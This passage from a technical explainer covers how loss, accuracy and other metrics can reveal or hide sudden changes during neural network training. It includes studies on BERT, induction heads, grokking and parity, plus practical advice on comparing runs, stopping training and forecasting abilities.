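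In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied a larger change in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it from three random seeds (the numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data) and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the training loss dropped steeply over 20,000–30,000 steps. Since the loss is continuous, no accuracy cut-off can explain that drop.

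At the same time, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply soon afterwards.

The usual measures of both changes have a cut-off. These measures are the share of words for which the related word gets the most attention, used for the heads, and BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues replaced the first with the amount of attention on the related word, and the second with the share p/(p + q), where p is the probability for the acceptable sentence and q the probability for the other. Both jumps were still clear with the new measures.

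The share p/(p + q) is continuous but can still rise steeply. It equals 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the log-likelihood margin, so it rises from 5% to 95% as m goes from −3 to +3 and changes little outside that range. The result for attention and the drop in the loss do not depend on this formula.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the optimizer had simply moved faster during the jump. Instead of training steps, they put three other measures on the horizontal axis in turn: the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of the path travelled. The abrupt changes remained in all three plots.

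They located each jump by finding the point where the slope of the curve increases most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the metric, t is the training step, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Any curve that isn't straight has a point where its slope changes most, so finding one does not prove that the change was sudden. The evidence for a sudden change is the shape of the curves around that point.

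In the most informative experiment, Chen and colleagues added a training penalty for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the clear jump in BLiMP accuracy never occurred. This connects the jump to a change inside the model, which no comparison of metrics could do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected other things the model needs for grammar.

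Even then, no single part of the network has to change abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly took on the same role and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. According to the survey, it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Different outcomes from different random seeds

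When the horizontal axis is model size, each point comes from a separate training run, usually the only one at that size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. For one task, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

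At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. A curve drawn from a single run at each size can jump just because one run comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one. In a similar counting task, one seed gave an abrupt curve and another a nearly straight one, with the same data and settings.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%.

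| Model size | Chance of success | Mean accuracy | Most common result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The chance of success and the mean each rise in equal steps, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task as models grew. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually, while the most common result jumped. An exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible and the two clusters appeared abruptly. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

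Exact match on a 40-digit sum could produce two clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any token in each test answer and averaged it over answers. The mean loss per token would hide most failures. If one token has a loss of 4 and the other 39 have a loss of 0.001, the model has less than a 2% chance of producing the whole answer when sampled, but the mean is only 0.10.

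The addition models still formed two clusters on this metric. The failed runs were more spread out in the counting task, so the separation was weaker.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters with a language model. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They trained 80 models this way for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every model scored around chance or better.

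In the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU also had more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had only one peak. In the 5% mixture, the MMLU loss even separated groups of models that all had accuracy near zero, so the accuracy metric had hidden these clusters.

In a third experiment, researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, but some scored 0%. Their losses also fell into clusters.

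These results are good evidence that some differences between models are close to all-or-nothing, whatever the metric. They are weaker evidence about large language models trained in the ordinary way, since nobody trains those hundreds of times, and resetting two layers is only a rough substitute. They also compare models at the end of training, so the two separate clusters could have come from either a sudden or a slow change during each successful run.

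## Changes that the loss curve hides

A sudden change in a model can be nearly invisible in its mean loss. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 1,000, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The mean loss falls by only 0.004. If the model learns 1,000 such skills at different times, each for a different thousandth of the text, the mean falls from 5 to 1 in steps too small to see, and the loss curve looks smooth.

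### Induction heads and the average over tokens

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, the head finds what followed the first "Mrs" and raises the logit of "Dursley". It relies on an earlier head that records, at each token, which token came before.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was 1–2% of training. Single-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never gained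 much from context.

All this appears on the ordinary loss curve as a small bump, a short stretch in which the loss falls faster. Even a visible bump is unusual. Olsson and colleagues expect most abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, to have only a microscopic effect on the curve.

The average loss also combines tokens that improve with tokens that get worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last part of a repeated "The Dursleys" fell sharply during the window. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose because the model now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again.

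Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in models' use of context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models also improved abruptly, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of context. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads form at about the same time as the improvement, based on about 15 checkpoints per run.

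The size of the drop in loss depends on how much of the data uses the new circuit, so the same kind of circuit causes a much larger drop when the whole task depends on it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a transformer on an artificial task in which the prompt pairs examples with labels. The network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the prompt, which gives a loss of about 0.69. Then induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

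The small bump in ordinary language models supports gwern's point in the forum debate that a smooth loss doesn't rule out an abrupt change.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Olsson and colleagues knew which mechanism to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. Their method, POLCA, first records the loss of each example separately. It then splits each change in that loss according to the direction in which the weights moved:

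change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope along the direction × distance moved along it)

Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another. If the weights move 0.1 along the first and 0.2 along the second, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.2, so the loss stays the same.

The full formula adds a correction for curvature. POLCA uses the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints. It adds up the contributions over training to give each example one curve per direction, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

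Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They checked whether any group consisted mainly of digits that need a carry from the column to the right. They also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the sharpest change in slope came, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for grouping | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
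| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of each example | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change from each single weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss change along each POLCA direction | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The first column takes the best result over all groups, which favours methods that produce many groups. But luck is an unlikely explanation, since one of the two leading POLCA directions already produced a group with 90% carries. The second column is weaker evidence because, as with the formula for locating jumps in BERT, the point where the slope changes most can come late without any sudden change.

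In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. For some groups, the curve along one direction changed suddenly while the loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. This shows that different parts of the weight change affected the loss at different times. The model's predictions didn't necessarily jump, because a sudden improvement along one direction can be offset by a worsening along another.

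Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried POLCA only on small models. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute, and the method needs frequent checkpoints, which may be impractical for large training runs.

### Accuracy that changes while the outputs are tiny

The loss can also hide a change that affects every example, because a tiny change in the logits can change which one is highest. In a ten-class task, suppose every wrong class has a logit of 0 and the correct class has a logit of −0.001. The model's answer is wrong, with a loss of 2.3035. Raising the correct logit to +0.001 makes the answer right but lowers the loss only to 2.3017. If this happens on every example, accuracy rises from 0% to 100% while the loss falls by 0.0018.

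Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found large changes of this kind in networks with very small starting weights. Accuracy rose quickly, dropped, and recovered much later. They saw this "well" in ReLU networks on MNIST handwritten digits, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and in linear networks with several layers. Training and test accuracy both fell, so the drop was not overfitting.

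Accuracy first rose with no visible change in the loss. It then fell, typically reaching its low point around the time the loss began to fall noticeably. Someone watching only the loss would miss the early rise in accuracy and think progress began around the time accuracy was lowest.

Gusev and colleagues explain the well in three stages:

- **Target-driven organization:** Training adds a weak signal towards the right answers. It soon outweighs the random outputs of the starting weights, so most answers are right although all the outputs are still tiny.
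- **Degeneracy bottleneck:** A few patterns in the outputs grow much faster than the rest and take over the ranking. In an MNIST network, the predictions covered fewer classes near the low point, and fewer hidden neurons contributed to them.
- **Recruitment and recovery:** The outputs become large and the loss falls. The leading patterns stop growing as they approach their targets, and the others catch up.

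### Accuracy that goes to 100%, to 0% and back

Gusev and colleagues prove that the well can be as deep as possible for one simple task. A two-layer linear network minimizes squared error to learn a lookup table that assigns each of p inputs one of p outputs at random. Some outputs belong to several inputs, and others to one or none.

Early in training, while the network's outputs are tiny, the average score of the right answer is proportional to

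sinh(2t√n) / √n

where t is time and n is the number of inputs that share the output. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially later. The table uses arbitrary units, since the starting weights can make the actual scores as small as one likes.

| Time t | Right answer's score, n = 1 | Right answer's score, n = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
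| 3 | 202 | 40,700 |

At t = 0.1, the right answer's score is nearly the same for all inputs, and in a wide network it exceeds the random variation from the starting weights. Later, on an input whose correct output is rare, the random part of a popular output's score grows faster than the right answer's score, so the network wrongly answers with a popular output. Only a tiny share of inputs in a large table have the most popular outputs, so almost every answer becomes wrong.

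In the proof, the starting weights first shrink towards zero, and then the table and the network's width grow together. In this limit, accuracy approaches 100% at one time and 0% at a later time, while the change in the loss up to that later time approaches zero. Accuracy then returns to 100% and stays there if the width is more than about 63% of p. About 63% of the outputs belong to at least one input, so a narrower network cannot represent the whole table.

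If every output belongs to exactly one input, all the patterns grow at the same rate. Gusev and colleagues prove that accuracy in the two-layer network then never falls. A one-layer linear network cannot have a large, temporary drop in accuracy either. If its final accuracy is 97%, it can never drop by more than 3 percentage points during training.

The proofs cover only linear networks, and recovery from ordinary random weights remains unproved for three or more layers. In the experiments, larger starting weights usually made accuracy rise more steadily. The well therefore clearly shows that accuracy can contain information missing from the loss, but it won't necessarily appear in every training run.

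The choice of checkpoint can also matter. Narrow networks trained on the random table reached very high accuracy early, then settled at a much lower accuracy after long training. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest squared error would have produced a worse classifier.

### A flat training loss with improving features

The training loss can also stay flat while a network's features improve. This happened in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network while the circuit formed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that it can happen even when the training loss is far above zero.

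In their main experiment, 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons learned addition modulo 31 from 768 of the 961 possible pairs. The researchers chose the settings and a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000 using earlier runs, before drawing the 20 test runs. Throughout that window, every network classified all the training pairs correctly. Each network's training loss stayed near 1.5, with its highest value only 6.3–7.8% above its lowest, while its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to 91.7–98.4%.

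The hidden features also changed. For modular addition, useful features depend only on the sum of the two inputs. The share of variation in the features that depended only on this sum rose from about 2% to 11.5%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether the features already supported correct answers by refitting the readout, the last layer, which turns features into logits. At selected checkpoints, they froze the features and fitted a new readout to the training pairs by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights. They tested the new readout on the held-out pairs but never put it into the network, so it did not affect training.

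The refitted readout first exceeded 90% accuracy at step 6,500 in every run, while the network's own readout did so between steps 9,631 and 11,665. For more than 3,000 steps, the features contained enough information to answer most new questions, but the network's last layer did not use it well.

### An optimizer with steps of fixed length

The optimizer in these experiments helps explain how the weights could keep moving. In ordinary gradient descent, a small gradient produces a small step. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan rescale every step, apart from weight decay, to a fixed length, so a gradient a thousand times smaller moves the weights just as far.

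They also change the direction of the step in the hidden layer. Suppose the gradient has a strength of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An ordinary step would move 100 times as far along the first, but their "supported-Polar" step moves equally far along both. This step is close to that of Muon, an optimizer that also balances directions, but it doesn't use momentum, the running average of past gradients. Weight decay stops the logits from growing without limit, which can keep the loss above zero.

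The result depends on the optimizer and settings. Networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar test in 117 of 120 runs, but none did when the researchers changed the modulus to 23 or the width to 512 without retuning. When they replaced the Polar step with a fixed-length step in the ordinary gradient direction, the networks still generalized, but the training loss kept falling.

In all ten runs of a one-block transformer at modulus 113, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy improved. The median rise in loss was 33%. This required an extra factor that slowly shrank the logits, and without it the loss fell by 7–10% during the same improvement. The refitted readout was also less useful for this model, because it was less accurate than the network itself unless the researchers restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training features.

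Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that the training loss can stay nearly flat while held-out accuracy goes from zero to 100%. The proof starts from specially constructed weights, and for modulus 101 it needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons. It doesn't show that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches weights like these. Together, the proof and the experiments show that a network can learn something useful while its training loss stays flat, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

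### Features and readout at different speeds

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied the same division between features and readout with more standard training methods. They trained transformers and simpler networks on modular addition, permutations and parity.

Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension. They project the features onto a random set of directions and check whether a linear rule can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which this works at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

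In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy jumped, which would not be expected if the network started learning useful features only at the jump. Roughly 20–80% of the total fall measured on training data, and 5–50% of that measured on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples. Both findings suggest that the features were improving slowly while the readout fitted the training data quickly.

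Chou and colleagues found a different pattern in a well-known example of delayed learning on MNIST, in which earlier researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. During the delay, the critical dimension rose and a newly fitted linear readout became less accurate on test images, so the features were getting worse rather than making hidden progress.

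The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data. Chou and colleagues therefore call the example spurious and attribute it to the training recipe. "Spurious" may be too strong, because the delay did occur, and small training sets also lengthen it in the original grokking tasks. The worsening of the features is better evidence of a different cause than the disappearance of the delay is.

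They found something similar in double descent, in which test performance gets worse during training and then recovers while the training loss keeps falling. In their example, some labels were deliberately wrong. A new readout fitted to the features did better on the correct labels than the network itself, and both the dip and this mismatch disappeared when the researchers removed the wrong labels.

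### Progress that neither curve shows

In the parity task, loss and accuracy can both stay flat while the weights move steadily toward a solution. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell whether a small, unknown set of bits in a long string contains an odd number of ones. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding only two of the three doesn't improve loss or accuracy, because the parity of those two predicts the answer correctly just 50% of the time.

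The networks saw new random examples at every step, so memorization could not explain why loss and accuracy stayed near chance for a long time before both improved abruptly.

Barak and colleagues argue that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the beginning. Each step adds a little to their weights, until they outweigh those of all the irrelevant bits. If training instead searched at random until it found the right bits, some runs should succeed almost immediately by chance, but none did in a million trials. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples also succeeded at similar times.

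They prove this for an idealized network that splits the input into blocks, with one relevant bit in each. It computes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums together. Suppose there are three blocks and all weights start at 1. On average, the gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged, while each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, which is v². The solution is

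v(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

so v grows without limit as t approaches 1. With 10,000 bits per block, the irrelevant weights together produce noise with a standard deviation of about 100. A relevant weight has little effect on the answer until it is of similar size.

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 52.8% |
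| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 93% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold during the first 90% of the run, while accuracy rises by only 0.03 percentage points. As inputs get longer, the share of training time spent near chance accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem is about accuracy; the evidence that loss can also be flat comes from the experiments with ordinary networks.

The growth does show up in the weights. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance increased during the plateau, and it changed differently when the network was trained on pure noise. Unlike the frequency-based measures of Nanda and colleagues, this measure can be calculated without knowing the finished solution.

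## Choosing and plotting metrics during training

People who watch a training run usually want to answer one of five questions, and no single metric is enough for all five. The table below introduces one metric, bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits and then by the text's length in bytes.

| Question | Metric that answers it | Metric that misleads |
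| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model still learning? | Held-out loss, and loss on the task's correct answers | Accuracy near its floor or ceiling |
| Which of two runs is better? | Bits per byte on the answers while accuracy is near chance, accuracy later | Any score from a single checkpoint |
| When should training stop? | Held-out loss after temperature scaling | Raw held-out loss, training accuracy |
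| Will an ability appear later? | Loss on worked solutions, pass rate from repeated sampling | Loss on general text, accuracy near chance |
| Is the model good enough to use? | Accuracy under the conditions of use | Loss and partial credit |

### What each metric responds to

| Metric | Responds to | Hardly changes when | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss on the answers | Log-probability of the correct answer | Correct answers are near 100% | A few confident errors can dominate it |
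| Bits per byte | The same, per byte of text | The same | Only the reference wording counts |
| Correct-answer probability | Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities are near 0 or 1 | Large relative gains on hard questions look like nothing |
| Margin | Gap to the strongest rival | The correct answer and its rival rise together | Larger logits widen it without changing any answer |
| Brier score | Probabilities of all the answers | Predictions are nearly certain | More even guessing improves it |
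| Token edit distance | Number of wrong tokens | Errors only change from one wrong token to another | Shorter wrong answers can score better |
| Repeated-sampling pass rate | Chance that a sampled answer passes | Passes are too rare for the number of samples | A weak checker passes wrong answers |
| Accuracy | Whether the chosen answer is right | No answer crosses the cut-off | Tiny changes near the cut-off look large |

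Unlike loss per token, bits per byte does not depend on how many tokens the tokenizer splits a text into. If the total loss on the answer "Canberra" is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits, the score is 0.5 bits per byte, because the word has eight bytes.

The loss is better than the correct-answer probability for tracking hard questions because it is very sensitive to changes in tiny probabilities. But this also makes the mean loss easier for a single answer to skew. If the correct-answer probability on one question out of 100 drops from 0.01 to 0.000001, the mean loss rises by 0.09.

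A model can improve its edit distance during training by switching from long wrong answers to empty outputs, because the edit distance between an empty output and the target is only the target's length.

### Telling whether the model is still learning

Accuracy can stay near its baseline for a long time during training. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tested checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens, on Portuguese benchmarks. On some benchmarks, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion training tokens to score 5% above the baseline. For at least the first 6% of the run, those scores could not have shown whether the model was learning.

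A noisy accuracy curve can even trend in the wrong direction. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The model's accuracy drifted downwards during training, while its loss on the reference solutions improved smoothly.

You can check for a trend with the rank correlation between score and training step, which is 1 if each checkpoint scores higher than the one before and near 0 if there is no trend. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, only three benchmarks had both a correlation above 0.8 and a reasonable level of noise.

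If the loss on the task's answers is also flat, the distance the weights have moved may still show progress, as it did in the parity experiments. However, weights also move when a network learns nothing useful.

### Comparing two runs

Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and assuming that whichever dataset produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by also training the larger models. They used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which gave 1,050 models.

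The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better model at the largest size. Random guessing would score 50%. When models with 150 million parameters were compared by their accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, decision accuracy was about 80%.

For much smaller models, the probability of the correct answer was a better guide than accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. Using it also raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from about chance to 80%. With this kind of metric, several benchmarks were more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the large model's compute.

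Continuous metrics that penalize probability on wrong answers did not share correct-answer probability's advantage over accuracy, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that predictability drops when the calculation includes the wrong choices. That advantage also disappeared as the small models grew, and accuracy tended to be the better predictor once they used at least a tenth of the target model's compute.

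Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer an explanation for why some benchmarks guide such decisions better than others. They define two quantities:

- Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean.

Suppose 25 models score between 38% and 44%, with a mean of 41%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across its last checkpoints. The signal is 6/41, the noise is 0.6/41, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

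Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated little with it. Heineman and colleagues then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models are used to predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models.

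| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decisions, usual score | Decisions, bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

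Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. But the formula for decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same metric, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models predict which large model will have fewer bits per byte, not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict which large model will solve more problems. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance whichever metric they used for the small models, and exceeded 80% only when they scored both the small and large models by correct-answer probability.

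In a follow-up, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that a metric with a cut-off can beat the continuous ones. They had small models read worked solutions written by a stronger model. At each token, they checked whether the solution's next token was among the small model's five most probable, and they gave common tokens more weight. On the DataDecide models, this score picked the right dataset in more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the target model.

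The cut-off hides little gradual change here because each solution contributes up to 1,000 tokens. Some are always close to the cut-off, so the average moves in small steps. A benchmark that gives one right-or-wrong mark per question has far fewer marks that a small improvement could change.

### Noise in a comparison

A difference in score between two runs means little without an estimate of how much each run's score varies between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that the ARC Challenge accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a training method appeared to raise the score on BLiMP, the collection of grammar tests, by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but the average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28 points.

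Averaging the last few checkpoints takes little extra work if they are already saved. In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, it usually changed decision accuracy on single benchmarks by less than a percentage point, but raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. For unfinished runs, a moving average predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint at almost every stage of training.

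Bits per byte is also noisy. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that evaluating the same weights on a different type of GPU shifted the result by up to 0.0045. Testing both models in the same session removes most of this noise, leaving the variation between training seeds as the standard for judging the difference between them.

Comparing the runs question by question also helps. Suppose two models each get about half of 400 questions right. Only the first is right on 30 questions, and only the second is right on 18. The first scores 3 points higher, with a standard error of √48/400, or 1.7 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would double the standard error to 3.5 points.

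Choosing and plotting metrics carefully doesn't make a comparison fair if one run had better settings. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings, such as learning rates, for models of several sizes. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If each method is run with only one setting, a comparison between two small models may mostly reflect luck in tuning.

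They also suggest plotting accuracy against loss for checkpoints of both methods to check whether loss is a fair basis for comparison. If all the points lie on one curve, equal loss means similar ability. This check matters most when the methods use different training data.

### Deciding when to stop

A common stopping rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and ends the run when that loss has not improved for a set number of evaluations. This rule can reject a more accurate checkpoint if the model has also become more confident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) calculates how much accuracy must rise to offset the added confidence. Suppose a two-class model is right 80% of the time, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. If these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01 later in training, accuracy has to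 reach 87.3% before the loss is as low as before, so the rule would reject a checkpoint with 87% accuracy.

Berta and colleagues tested their alternative, choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, on two image networks and three datasets, with ten runs each. It gave a lower final test loss than choosing by raw loss, even when they applied temperature scaling to both chosen models. Choosing by accuracy was less consistent. On tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, their method again helped in most cases, but results on smaller datasets were noisier. The Brier score is a simpler option that avoids fitting a temperature after every epoch, and it is less sensitive to sudden changes in confidence.

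Accuracy is a sensible stopping metric if only the final answers matter, but choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy also favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will be about 2 points above the average. The chosen checkpoint's accuracy should therefore be measured again on a fresh test set.

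Stopping rules can also end a run too early. A rule that stops training after 10,000 steps without improvement would have ended Power and colleagues' division run long before the network generalized. Such long delays are known mainly from small artificial tasks, so they are a weak reason to extend an ordinary run.

### Forecasting an ability

In forecasts of a model's performance, the choice of text for measuring loss can matter more than the choice between a continuous metric and accuracy. Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model's scores to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of the same data, and averaged the results over six benchmarks. R² is the share of variation that the fitted curves explain.

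| Score of the small model | R² | Mean error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy or pass rate | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Token edit distance | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Correct-answer probability | 0.19 | 303 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on a stronger model's worked solutions | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| The same, with more weight on some tokens | 0.87 | 1.4 |

The error of 303 points comes mostly from one benchmark where the fitted curve predicted impossible scores. Even excluding that benchmark, switching from accuracy to a continuous metric often helped little. The large improvement came from scoring worked solutions, which resemble the long, continuous training texts more than bare answers do. The fits are rough because each benchmark had only 15 data points.

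The weighted loss did no better than loss on general web text in a different kind of comparison, in which Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from several families. Its rank correlation with benchmark scores was 0.33, compared with 0.36 for web text loss. A combination of many token-level scores reached 0.81, but setting its weights required known results from other benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues also made forecasts within a single training run, fitting curves to the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points using scores on worked solutions, 5.9 using general loss and 5.5 using compute. The scores on worked solutions gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the one based on compute was almost exact.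 Each benchmark's forecasts were checked against only one final checkpoint, so an almost exact forecast may be partly luck.

For tasks with a checker, the pass rate over many attempts can show improvement earlier. Krajewski and colleagues found that −ln(pass@k) falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts k, and falls faster for models trained with more compute. A formula based on this pattern, fitted to smaller runs and at most 32 attempts, predicted the remaining results with a mean relative error of 7.9%.

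Any such forecast assumes that a model can learn the ability from its training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4's web text, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. They also found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute that varies by task.

Long extrapolations are risky even for loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs at sizes up to 134 million parameters, and one had the lower loss throughout that range. Their prediction of whether it would still have the lower loss at much larger sizes depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same loss floor.

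### Deciding whether a model is good enough

If a program will act on an answer without anyone checking it, the relevant metric is the share of answers that are completely right. Suppose two models write ten-token product codes. The first makes exactly one mistake in every code. The second gets half the codes completely right and makes five mistakes in each of the others. The first model has a lower average edit distance (1 versus 2.5), but it never produces a usable code.

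The test has to match the intended use, including the prompt, the way the model selects tokens and the number of attempts. A pass@100 of 90% is of little use to someone who gets one attempt and cannot tell which answers are right. The test also has to be large enough for the required accuracy, since even a perfect score on 100 questions is weak evidence that a model is at least 99% accurate.

Partial credit is the right measure when the user benefits from partly correct work. If a translator corrects every draft by hand, edit distance is a reasonable estimate of the work left to do. If a doctor uses a predicted risk to choose between several treatments, the probabilities matter, so the Brier score or the loss is more informative than accuracy at one cut-off.

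### Checking a suspicious jump or plateau

In a hypothetical training run, a model learns addition. The test has 400 sums with one-token answers, and on each sum the model splits nearly all its probability between the right answer and one plausible wrong answer. Accuracy is close to zero at first, then jumps from 14% to 55% between steps 30,000 and 40,000.

| Step | Accuracy | Share with margin above −1 | Mean loss | Loss, 360 sums without a carry | Loss, 40 sums with a carry |
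| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0% | 14% | 1.95 | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 45% | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.02 |
| 30,000 | 14% | 76% | 1.31 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
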